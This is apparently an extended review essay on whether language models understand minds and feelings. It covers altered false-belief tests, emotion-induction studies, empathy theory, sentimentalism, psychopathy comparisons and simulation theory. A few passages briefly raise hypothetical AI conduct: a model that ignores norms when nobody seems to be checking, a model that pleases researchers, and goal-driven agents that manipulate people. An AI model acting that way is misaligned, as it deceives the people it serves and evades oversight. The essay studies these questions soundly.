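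| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket and then on the box, in plain view | 97% |
| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | 97% |
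| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The last result is the most damaging. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so working out where he thinks it is requires no subtle reasoning about perception. GPT-3.5 still gave Mark the belief that John holds in the usual story.

The results were less uniform when Ullman asked what Sam, who is delighted to find the transparent bag, loves eating. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the food she could see, by 58% to 36%, although it had just given a 95% chance that she believed the bag held chocolate. Ullman had first reported a wrong answer to this question too, and he traced the difference to a stray double space in the prompt, which makes the result poor evidence for either view.

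Ullman thinks that failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261. Saying that it is over 99% successful at multiplication would be misleading, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned the method. The comparison is good, but people who know the method also get long multiplications wrong when they lose track of a digit, so the kind of error matters. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's errors looked like answers to a different question rather than slips.

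### The same failures in GPT-4

Ullman tried a few stories on one model. Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on six datasets. They also turned his alterations into a set of 183 questions for the GPT models. GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of the questions about belief on the original versions of stories like the one about the cat. It got none right when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them. It did better when somebody told the absent character about the move (83.3%) and when the question was about the other character (68.8%).

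An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with the object on top. Newer models did better on the familiar stories but worse on these altered ones. One would expect this if the newer models had learned the familiar plot more firmly, and it is hard to explain if they had simply become better at theory of mind.

Shapira and colleagues also compared Kosinski's stories, in which the character is always mistaken, with stories from a dataset that includes characters who know the truth. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories and 52% on comparable questions from the dataset. They concluded that the models have some theory-of-mind ability but rely heavily on shortcuts.

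### Failures of reading and failures about minds

A system can also fail on an altered story for reasons unrelated to beliefs. To conclude that Sam believes the bag contains popcorn, a reader must realise that transparent plastic lets people see inside, that someone reading a label is also looking at the bag, and that Sam will recognise popcorn. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, wrote these steps into the story one at a time to find out where models went wrong. They asked GPT-3.5 and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 about each of 14 scenarios 20 times.

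| What the researchers changed | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the container is transparent | 20% |
| Added that anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Added that she looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| Added that she looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| Added that she looks and recognises what the label reads | 27% |
| Added that she looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |

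GPT-4 scored 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so it systematically chose the answer that matched the label. Telling it what transparency means made no difference, but telling it that the character recognised the contents nearly solved the problem. GPT-3.5 improved too, but only to 54%. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did something more sophisticated than pattern matching, but that its theory of mind was less robust than people's.

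Their last two rows are controls. If the successful addition only drew attention away from the label and towards the contents, adding that the character "visualises" the contents should work as well, since the sentence is otherwise the same. That wording helped, but much less, so GPT-4 used the fact that she knew what was inside. The result is still only partial evidence of theory of mind, because the addition stated what she knew, and working that out from what she can see is a large part of what the task is meant to test.

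People in Strachan's study were also relatively unsuccessful with the transparent container, as Pi and colleagues note. Readers generally assume that a writer mentions a label for a reason, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful may give it the same habit. A fair test should therefore give people the same altered stories and compare their errors with the model's. If people also choose the label, the item is a poor way to distinguish inference from pattern reproduction. But this can't explain every failure, since it would be surprising if many adults thought that Mark would look for the cat in the place he had just taken it from.

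### Reasoning models and new alterations

Ullman foresaw that publishing his stories would make them less useful, because later models could train on them and pass without any general improvement. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote new stories based on his principles. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini, and Anthropic's Claude with and without step-by-step reasoning. On the standard Sally–Anne stories, all of them got everything right except Grok-3-mini, which made one mistake on the harder version.

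The averages below for the altered stories come from the scores for each item, which include half marks for partly correct answers.

| Model | Misleading labels, altered | Moved objects in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 25% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 69% | 0% |

The first column covers eight items and the second only four, so small differences between models mean little, but the contrast between the columns is large. The 2025 models mostly passed altered tasks that GPT-3.5 had failed, such as the one with the transparent bag. They still failed when a character returned to a room where the moved object was visible, either in a transparent container or on top of something. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude's reasoning summary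 called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues doubt that this is mere pattern matching. They think people solve such items by picturing the room, which a model working from text can't easily do. That may be part of the explanation, but the same models passed the altered label stories, and working out that someone can see popcorn through a bag also takes some picturing. The question may also just be slightly ambiguous, since Adu might walk towards the chest out of habit before he notices the flower. Still, the wrong answer is the correct answer to the familiar story, and Claude's summary named that story.

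The results also suggest that publication alone may not explain why models passed the label stories. Ullman published the popcorn bag story in the same paper as the stories with transparent boxes and with the cat on the basket. If models passed the label stories only because they had trained on his paper, they should have passed the others too. However, models might have seen more discussion of the popcorn bag, which became the standard example.

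Some of the new stories were about feelings. In one, Jake, who loves shoes, believes a friend who tells him that a shoe box contains toys. Because he expects toys, the shoe brand on the label shouldn't delight him. DeepSeek R1 reached this conclusion in its written reasoning but then abandoned it, partly because a shoe enthusiast might be excited by the label anyway. Jake's belief was available to the model, but the usual link between shoes and a shoe lover's delight overrode it. This is only one response, but it shows how an emotion item can be altered by changing a character's belief and leaving the emotional cue in place.

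De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding an answer they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's improvement from 69% to 100% on the label stories fits this. But they also cite benchmark results from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which suggest that more reasoning can also strengthen a habit. The benchmark mixes false-belief stories, in which the character didn't see the object being moved, with true-belief stories, in which the character knows where it is. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief stories and fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief stories. Its average was 64% both times, but a test with only false-belief stories would have missed the decline. OpenAI's o1 showed no such trade-off. With more effort, it improved from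 37% to 49% on true-belief stories and stayed near 97% on false-belief ones.

Other researchers use programs to search for stories that a model will get wrong. According to *OSCToM* (2026), one such program, ExploreToM, caused large drops in the scores of models such as Meta's Llama-3-70B. These searches reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought of. But because the programs look for failures on purpose, their results don't show how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

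### Testing false and true beliefs together

The most thorough recent study of this problem, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, from the OLMo, Gemma, Qwen, K2 and Llama families. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the biggest commercial models.

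In one of their 12 scenarios, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed watches her do it in only half the versions. The last sentence is either "Ed thinks the keys are in the…" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the…". The researchers also varied the order in which the story mentions the two rooms, to rule out a preference for the first or last one. These variations gave 192 items. For each, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two rooms as the next word.

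Larger models did better when Ed hadn't seen the object being moved, and so had a false belief about where it was, and worse when he had seen it. The wording of the last sentence explained much of this. Models did well on false beliefs and badly on true ones when that sentence used "thinks", but the pattern reversed when it used "goes to get".

The effect is easiest to see in OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report its accuracy after the first stage of training. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the old place (the hall, in Ed's case), calculated from their figures. A perfect system would score 100 when the character missed the move and 0 when he saw it.

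| Parameters | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 23 | 29 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 0 | 56 | 31 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 25 | 98 | 65 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model nearly always named the old place, even when the character had watched the move. This is a clear case of the Clever Hans effect, in which a cue produces correct answers without understanding. The model would have scored 94% on a test made up only of false-belief stories with "thinks", above the 83% that people scored on false beliefs.

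But the table also contains evidence for inference. After "goes to get", the 32-billion model named the old place 83% of the time if the character had missed the move and 25% if he had seen it. A system that ignored what the character saw couldn't produce that 58-point gap. The gap was 44 points for the 13-billion model and close to zero for the smallest. So the larger models did take into account what the character had seen, although the word "thinks" could outweigh it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues likewise say their results don't necessarily imply an absence of genuine theory of mind.

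Language models do worse on questions about a character's belief when the belief is true than when it is false. Ordinary English may explain this. People who know that Bo went to the store usually say that Alex *knows* it. If they say that Alex *thinks* so, they often mean that they aren't sure or that Alex is wrong. A model that learned this pattern would expect a mismatch between belief and fact after "thinks". The same wording affects people in a similar way. Adults also find the true-belief questions slightly harder, though the difference is much smaller than in models.

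To test whether the word "thinks" was the cause, the team used *steering*, which means adding or removing a pattern of internal activity to see how a model's output changes. They recorded how the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model differed between "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of the other 11 scenarios. Adding this difference while the model processed a "goes to get" item made it answer more as if it had read "thinks", improving its accuracy on false beliefs and lowering it on true ones. Removing the difference from "thinks" items improved its answers on true beliefs. However, adding the difference to false-belief items that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy.

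Later training changed the pattern without removing it. Training models to follow instructions improved their weak results on false beliefs with "goes to get". Training them to reason made those results worse and lowered accuracy on true beliefs, although overall accuracy rose. But the method scores only the next word, so it doesn't test what a reasoning model would answer after writing out its steps.

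Contamination can't explain the OLMo results. The team searched the public training data and found links to web pages associated with the test, but the captured pages didn't include the stories. The training data presumably included many other stories like Sally's, and the researchers say that measuring their effect would require training a model without them. The study therefore separates relying on a pattern from having seen the test, which critics often conflate. A model can do the first without the second.

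### What a pass or a failure shows

If a model passes the opaque-bag story but fails the transparent one, it didn't properly use the changed fact in the second story. The earlier pass is then only weak evidence that the model inferred Sam's belief, because the model answers "chocolate" whether or not Sam can see the popcorn. The failure doesn't show that the model can never infer a belief. Researchers can distinguish reliance on a pattern from trouble with reading by checking whether the wrong answer is the one the familiar story calls for, and whether spelling out a missing step corrects it. Both were true of GPT-4 in 2023, which suggests a strong tendency to repeat the familiar answer and a partial ability to infer beliefs.

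A model that passes both stories isn't simply following the label every time or naming the real contents every time. It may still be following a more detailed pattern that covers transparent bags, especially now that many people have discussed them. The evidence for inference is stronger if the model also passes unpublished stories altered in unrelated ways, and keeps its answer when a change shouldn't matter. If a sceptic explains every new pass by a more detailed pattern, the pattern will eventually take account of what people see, hear and remember. It would then be hard to say how following the pattern differs from working out what people believe.

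Ullman argues that even a model that passed every variation of the theory-of-mind tests might lack theory of mind, because people judge minds by the process behind the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. He compares a recorded message that wishes everyone a nice day with a person who says it and means it. This is a reasonable position, but no test of a model's answers could refute it, so anyone who holds it should say what evidence about a model's internal process would change their mind.

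## The view that understanding emotion and morality requires feeling

Suppose a chatbot passed every altered story, including unpublished ones, and worked out from Ana's father's illness that she would be relieved to lose the prize. Some philosophers and psychologists would say that it still lacked something important, because it felt nothing about Ana, her father or anyone else. They can grant that the chatbot inferred her relief from the facts, but they don't think inference is enough for understanding.

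This view holds that empathy, moral judgement and caring about a norm all require feeling. These are three separate claims, and it's possible to accept one and reject another. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn thinks machines can't have empathy, but she doesn't think morality always requires it. Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, thinks moral norms rest on emotional reactions, yet he is a critic of empathy.

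### Misselhorn's conditions for empathy

In *Seeing Others as Ends in Themselves*, Misselhorn defines empathy as a representation of another individual's feeling that meets three conditions. Congruence means the empathiser has the same type of feeling as the other person, though not every nuance of it. Asymmetry means the empathiser has the feeling only because the other person does, and the feeling fits the other person's situation better than the empathiser's own. Other-awareness means the empathiser is at least dimly aware that the feeling belongs to the other person.

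Suppose Ana's friend Tom has no stake in the prize. When he hears the result, he feels relief because Ana does, and he knows the relief is really hers. Tom meets all three conditions that Misselhorn uses to separate empathy from similar states.

| State | Example | Congruence | Asymmetry | Other-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Tom feels Ana's relief | yes | yes | yes |
| Emotional contagion | a child cries because another child is crying | yes | yes | no |
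| Shared feeling | two parents are proud of their child | yes | no | not necessarily |
| Rational understanding | somebody works out another person's feeling from their behaviour | no | does not arise | yes |

In an article for The Conversation, Misselhorn argues that artificial systems fail the congruence condition because they don't know what it is like to feel something. The question of whether they meet the other two conditions therefore doesn't arise. They can still recognise emotions from faces, voices and words, and simulate an empathic response. So on her definition, a chatbot that inferred every feeling correctly would have rational understanding but not empathy.

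The argument is valid, but both of its premises are open to question. One is that empathy requires a matching feeling. Misselhorn herself raises a difficult case, in which she feels grief for a colleague who doesn't yet know that a loved one has died and so has no grief to match. She allows that her definition may have vague boundaries here. Harrelson, in *Intention and empathy*, goes further and argues that matching theories can't account for empathy on someone's behalf or with members of other groups. But his own account requires the empathiser to direct an intention at the other person, so dropping the matching requirement wouldn't necessarily mean that machines can empathise.

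*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care usually uses a less demanding definition of empathy: understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. An AI system could plausibly do both. Much of this disagreement is about what "empathy" means, and distinguishing cognitive from affective empathy resolves a good part of it. The remaining question is whether the system's lack of feeling matters to the person who receives the reply.

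### Whether an unfelt reply can help

Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue that consciousness does matter for empathy, at least in medicine. According to Schaich Borg and Read, the three accept that some components of empathy are unconscious, but hold that a carer who wants to convey genuine care must consciously practise empathic attention. If they are right, no amount of training on better replies would enable a system that isn't conscious to convey genuine care.

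The psychologist Anat Perry (2023) gives a different reason in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. She argues that an AI gives up nothing by responding, so its response doesn't show the recipient that they are uniquely important. A nurse who stays after her shift to listen gives up part of her evening, whereas a chatbot would answer anyone else just as warmly. But this argument is more about effort and choice than feeling, since it would apply equally to a machine that really did feel for a million users at once without effort.

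*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* predicts that AI will recognise emotions well, but calls a reply untruthful if it seems to share an emotional experience, because the system has no experience to share. This is a good objection to a chatbot that writes "I feel your relief", but it doesn't apply to one that writes "You sound relieved", which is only about Ana.

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, leaving aside whether AI can be empathic. Inzlicht and colleagues think these expressions can make people feel understood and cared for. They cite evidence that people disclose more to virtual agents, because they worry less about being judged, and feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. In the team's own trials, ChatGPT didn't tire of expressing empathy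 or favour one group over another, but the trials were informal and so are weak evidence of impartiality.

Inzlicht and colleagues also list serious risks. People may come to find ordinary human sympathy disappointing, or leave comforting their friends to a machine. Unconditional empathy could encourage somebody who wants to exploit a partner. Inzlicht and colleagues treat Perry's point about feeling uniquely important as an open empirical question. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) now offers some evidence in her favour, reporting that people value the same reply more when they think a human wrote it.

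None of this refutes Misselhorn, because a reply can comfort someone without being empathic in her sense. She also argues that handing a lonely or ill person over to a machine treats them as an object, because it assumes that it doesn't matter whether anybody really listens to them. Evidence that people feel comforted can't answer this objection. It is persuasive when an institution replaces its carers with chatbots, but less so when an adult chooses to talk to a chatbot knowing that it feels nothing. *Why care resists coding* similarly objects mainly to AI that replaces the human part of care, not to AI that supports clinicians who remain accountable.

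### Inducing moods in language models

Misselhorn's other premise is that artificial systems feel nothing. Some experiments might seem to cast doubt on this, because language models report moods after reading emotional text. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about something that made them anxious, then put these passages before questionnaire items such as "I feel agonized over my problems" to see whether the models' ratings changed. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's reported anxiety and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its original level.

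In June 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a broader study in which Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues tried to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, according to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026). Wekenborg told Nautilus, in *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), that the team had run the analysis about a year earlier, so the results don't cover 2026 models.

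The experiment followed the usual procedure for people. The researchers first gave a model a text designed to induce one of the seven states. For disgust, the text referred to spoiled food and bodily fluids, and for stress it simulated job interviews and mental arithmetic, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Chatbots Mimic Human Emotions And Calm Down With Mindfulness, Study Reveals* (2026). They then asked the model to rate its state on a numerical scale. The ratings were specific to the state being induced, so a sadness prompt raised reported sadness but not disgust or anger.

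The researchers also gave the models ambiguous sentences to complete. The endings were more pessimistic after a sadness prompt than after a neutral one, as endings written by people with low mood tend to be. Finally, the researchers gave the models instructions for a breathing exercise, and the reported states became less intense.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026) includes comments from the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea, who thought the study was well executed. He pointed out that a neutral text lowered the scores much less than the breathing exercise did, so the drop wasn't just due to the passage of time. But sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels. He considered five runs per condition too few to support some of the percentages, and said the team had measured the negative bias in only one model. However,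 Wekenborg told Nautilus that the bias was harder to detect in smaller models, which suggests that the team looked for it in more than one.

Even with more runs, the ratings wouldn't show that a model feels sad. When a person rates their sadness at eight out of ten, the rating is evidence because people usually have some access to how they feel. A language model is likely to produce a high sadness rating after several sentences about loss, whether or not it feels anything. Wekenborg says she can't rule out that the models recognised the study's design and tried to please the researchers.

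The sentence-completion test looks more convincing because it contains no questions about feelings. Given an invented item such as "When she opened the letter, she found…", a sad person may write "bad news" because their mood brings it to mind. In a language model, the earlier sad text can directly make "bad news" more probable. A cheerful novelist would also write a gloomy ending for a gloomy chapter. The test therefore can't distinguish the effect of a mood from pattern reproduction, which would also continue the text in the same tone.

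The problem is especially clear with the breathing exercise. The models can't breathe, so slower breathing can't have lowered their scores. The simplest explanation is that calm text makes calm answers more likely. A useful control would be to ask the model how sad the narrator of the passage is, or how sad a reader would be. If those ratings rose and fell with the self-ratings, the self-ratings would be little evidence of anything beyond what the model had inferred about the text.

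Wekenborg doesn't think that language models have feelings, and her team proposes using them only as a cheap way to try out ideas about therapy before testing them on people. Even that use is contested, and in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schroeder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue against replacing human participants with models, partly because of how models respond to slight changes in wording.

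The study doesn't show that models feel nothing either. Measurements of internal activity can show whether emotion-like states influence a model's output, but not whether the model feels them. No test of a model's replies can settle whether it has empathy in Misselhorn's sense, because a system that feels and one that doesn't could give the same replies. Such tests can at most show whether a model recognises feelings and whether its replies help.

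### Moral judgement with and without emotion

The claim about moral judgement belongs to an older dispute between moral sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgements depend on emotions, and rationalists, who hold that reason can establish what is right. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that however closely we examine the facts of a wilful murder, we find only motives, intentions and events. He thinks we find the wrongness only when we notice our own disapproval.

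Prinz defends a modern version of this view. According to Misselhorn, he holds that moral norms trace back to basic norms that rest on emotional reactions, and that people can't settle disagreements about those basic norms by reasoning. If two societies react differently, neither is mistaken. Misselhorn objects that Prinz treats sexual taboos as typical moral norms, when they may not be moral norms at all. Prinz could reply that many people experience them as moral, so her objection relies on an idea of morality that he rejects.

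Immanuel Kant gave reason the central role in morality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he considers a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man's own promise would not get him the loan. A person can work this out without sympathy for the lender. Kant also describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to others' suffering but helps them out of duty, and he thinks this help has moral worth. Kant gave a role to one feeling, respect for the moral law, but he thought that reason produces it.

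If Kant is right, a system without emotions could in principle make good moral judgments, whereas on Hume's and Prinz's view its verdicts would be second-hand. A person who can't see red can still learn from others that ripe tomatoes are red, and a language model might similarly learn from text that people condemn murder. The model's agreement with people about murder would then be no evidence against sentimentalism, because people's emotions would have produced the verdicts it learned.

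Behavioural tests bear most directly on this claim if it means that nobody can reliably reach sound moral judgements without feeling. To test it, researchers would need unpublished altered scenarios about right and wrong. If the claim is true, a model without feelings should struggle with these, much as a person who can't see red should struggle to tell the colour of an unfamiliar fruit unless some other cue gives it away. If a language model kept judging unfamiliar cases well and for good reasons, and if it really felt nothing, then sound judgement would be possible without feeling. But a sentimentalist may mean instead that a verdict doesn't count as a moral judgement unless an emotion lies behind it. Test results couldn't refute that, because it is a claim about what a moral judgement is.

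### Kennett's argument from autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett uses autism to argue against the sentimentalists. She compares it with psychopathy and takes both to involve a lack of empathy. Yet many autistic people are conscientious and care a great deal about treating others properly. Some use explicit reasoning to work out how, because they can't easily tell what other people feel. Kennett concludes that empathy isn't necessary for moral agency and that psychopaths lack a concern for reasons, a view closer to Kant's than to Hume's.

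The weak point is what "empathy" covers, since a person can have difficulty with cognitive empathy but not affective empathy. Many autistic people say they find it hard to tell what others feel but respond with appropriate emotion once they know. Their example then shows that a person can be moral despite difficulties with cognitive empathy, the kind that language models seem best at, but not that a person can be moral without affective empathy. A sentimentalist can also argue that morality may depend on other emotions, such as distress at unfairness.

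The argument is also limited as evidence about machines. Even if Kennett is right that autistic people can be moral without empathy, they still feel pain, want things and get attached to others. Her examples are all people with a full emotional life of some kind, whereas the claim at issue is about systems that may have none.

### The comparison with psychopathy

Newspapers have often compared AI systems to psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, takes the comparison seriously and opens with Jack Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy. Abbott wrote in a memoir that he knew some emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". His description resembles the situation of a language model, which learned about emotions from text.

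Nerantzi argues that AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, but are good at choosing means to their ends. She cites evidence that psychopathic traits are associated with deficits in affective empathy but not cognitive empathy, which fits psychopaths' reputation as skilled manipulators. If a person can read feelings accurately and still treat others terribly, accurate inference isn't enough for good behaviour.

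Nerantzi also discusses several important differences between psychopaths and AI systems. Psychopaths are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, but there isn't enough evidence that either is true of AI systems. Misselhorn adds that psychopaths set their own purposes, whereas designers give artificial systems theirs. Nerantzi is also considering agents that pursue a goal as efficiently as possible. A chatbot that comments on Ana's disappointment may have no aim that manipulating her would advance, although the company that built it might.

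The comparison has often relied on an experiment about two kinds of rule. The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral violations, which affect other people's welfare or rights, from conventional ones, which only disturb the social order. Hitting a classmate is a moral violation, and talking in class is a conventional one. To test whether a child understands the difference, researchers ask whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Young children generally say that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong.

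In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in British secure hospitals such questions. The psychopaths didn't draw the distinction, and they mentioned victims' welfare less often than the others did when explaining why an act was wrong. Nerantzi takes this to mean that psychopaths treat every violation as conventional. She quotes some who, when asked why it is wrong to hit a child, answered, "It's not socially acceptable."

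However, when Blair asked whether an authority could permit an act, the psychopaths in his study did the reverse. They treated conventional violations as moral ones, saying they would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules, which is understandable in patients who hoped for release. If so, their answers may reflect how they wanted to appear more than what they understood.

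Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested this in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, so that nobody could look good by calling everything morally wrong. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners sorted the two kinds of violation, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld likewise found only small correlations between psychopathy and performance on tests of moral judgement.

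These results undermine the comparison with psychopaths as an argument that moral judgement requires feeling. That argument needs people whose emotional deficits leave them unable to tell what is morally wrong, but many psychopaths seem to know what is wrong and not care. The comparison is still a useful warning that a system could give excellent moral advice without any commitment to following it. Giving Turiel's questions to a language model wouldn't tell us much more, since many books explain why hitting people is worse than talking in class.

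### Knowing a norm and caring about it

A person can know a norm without caring about it. For example, a reader may be able to explain why a library requires silence but keep quiet only while the librarian is watching. Nerantzi argues that much of this missing care comes from moral emotions, and that people avoid harming others partly because they feel compassion and want to avoid guilt. On her account, an AI system can infer that someone is suffering, but it can't treat that person's interests as reasons that guide what it does.

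People often cite Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, to show how much choice depends on emotion. After a brain tumour and surgery damaged Elliot's frontal lobes, he became emotionally numb and struggled with trivial decisions such as choosing a doctor's appointment. Damasio suspected that Elliot could no longer assign different values to his options. The case is good evidence that human decision-making relies on emotion, but weaker evidence about machines, because a system that never used emotions to rank its options can't lose that ability as Elliot did.

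The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view allows for a more intellectual kind of caring. As Nerantzi explains, he thinks that someone who can't see why injuring another person counts against an action is still judging that it doesn't. By the same reasoning, caring about a norm might mean treating it as a reason and acting on it, whether or not one feels guilt, in which case Kant's cold man would care about his duty.

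If caring means only this, behavioural tests can provide evidence of it. Researchers could check whether a model follows a norm when breaking it would help with its task, when the prompt doesn't mention the norm, and when nothing suggests that anyone is checking. They could also check whether the model tries to repair the damage after breaking a norm. A model that recites the purpose of a rule but ignores the rule whenever that is convenient would fail. A model that passed would care about norms in the sense that matters most to the people its actions affect, though anyone who thinks caring must be felt would still want to know whether the model feels anything when a norm is broken.

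## The view that inference and imitation are not opposites

Supporters of the fourth view think inferring and mirroring are less opposed than supporters of the first two views assume when they disagree about which one language models do. People learn many norms by copying, and they may also understand one another by a kind of mirroring. Some philosophers add that if a system always behaves as though it understands minds, there may be no further question of whether it really does.

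### Two accounts of how people understand each other

Suppose the rules of the competition allow an appeal, and Ana's friend Tom wonders whether she will file one. He knows that the winner must spend a year abroad and that Ana wants to stay near her ill father, so he concludes that she won't appeal.

According to one account, called theory-theory, Tom applies general knowledge about how minds work. The account holds that people have something like a scientific theory of the mind, though most of them couldn't state it. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children build this theory as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them when evidence contradicts them. One principle of the theory might be that people normally do what they believe will get them what they want. Ana wants to stay at home and believes that dropping the matter will let her, so Tom predicts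 that she will drop it.

Simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in 1986, doesn't need the principle. Tom imagines having Ana's father, her wishes and her choice. He applies his own decision-making to these pretend inputs and reaches a pretend decision not to appeal. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's version, Tom then looks inward to identify the state he has produced and attributes it to Ana. Gordon thinks Tom can skip looking inward. Once Tom has imagined himself as Ana, he only has to ask whether an appeal is worth filing, and he can learn from his answer what she thinks.

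The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate its behaviour from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and test it. Simulation is like the second method, with a person's own mind as the model.

The accounts predict different mistakes. Simulators must make an effort to keep their own wishes out of the process, so if Tom is ambitious, he should tend to expect an appeal because he would file one himself. People do make mistakes like this, but a theory-theorist can attribute them to a bad principle, such as "other people want what I want". Many researchers now think that people use both methods. Heal, for instance, limits simulation to cases where one thought gives a reason for the next. To predict how a drug will affect Ana's mood, by contrast,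 Tom needs to know something about the drug.

If people simulate even some of the time, re-creating someone's state of mind can't be the opposite of inferring it. Tom starts from what Ana wants and believes whichever method he uses, so he is inferring in both cases. Simulating her state of mind is very different from offering condolences just because they usually follow the news of a lost prize. Simulation theory therefore removes one objection to mirroring, but it doesn't show that reproducing patterns is a form of understanding.

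It is also unclear whether a language model could simulate Ana at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do in a high wind, his answer would depend on his knowledge of physics. He thought that pretending to be another person would likewise depend on a theory. Heal and Goldman replied that no theory is needed when the two systems work alike, as two human minds do. On their view, Tom can simulate Ana without a theory, but a language model may be about as unlike Ana as Tom is unlike a bridge. If so, it would need something closer to a theory. Currie (2026) argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that GPT-4o has no emotions, values or point of view, but allows that it might have a theory of our minds without having a mind itself.

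A supporter of the fourth view can answer that simulation, on one influential definition, means reusing a mechanism for a job other than its main one. A chatbot seems to do this when it uses the same network to write its own replies and to predict what Ana will say in a story. But a language model learns to predict other people's words before developers train it to reply as an assistant, whereas people use their decision-making first to run their own lives and second to predict others. Nobody has shown that what the model learns resembles human decision-making closely enough for Heal and Goldman's reply to apply.

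### Mirror neurons

In the 1990s, researchers seemed to find a neural basis for simulation theory. Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma was recording from single cells in a region of the macaque brain involved in actions such as grasping. Some of these cells also fired between trials, while a monkey sat still and watched an experimenter handle objects. The researchers named them mirror neurons and proposed that they represent the intention behind an action, whoever performs it. In 1998, Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese linked mirror neurons to simulation theory.

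Brain scans later suggested something similar for human emotions. Wicker and colleagues reported in 2003 that one area, the left anterior insula, was especially active both when people inhaled foul smells and when they watched videos of disgusted faces.

Later research has not supported the claim about intentions. Cells that fire while a monkey watches an action may not enable it to understand the action. Some critics proposed that the cells may fire because other parts of the brain have already identified the intention. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed a decade of further research in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* and concluded that mirror-neuron areas of the brain help people distinguish, say, one type of grip from another, but not infer what someone intends. They found strong evidence that these areas help people copy body movements. They also report that researchers had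 failed to find evidence that a faulty mirror system explains autism.

The early claims sounded stronger than they were because researchers used terms loosely. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, notes that they had used "action understanding" for processes as different as perceiving a movement and working out an intention from its context. According to *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, criticism by Gregory Hickok and others has since led to a more cautious reappraisal.

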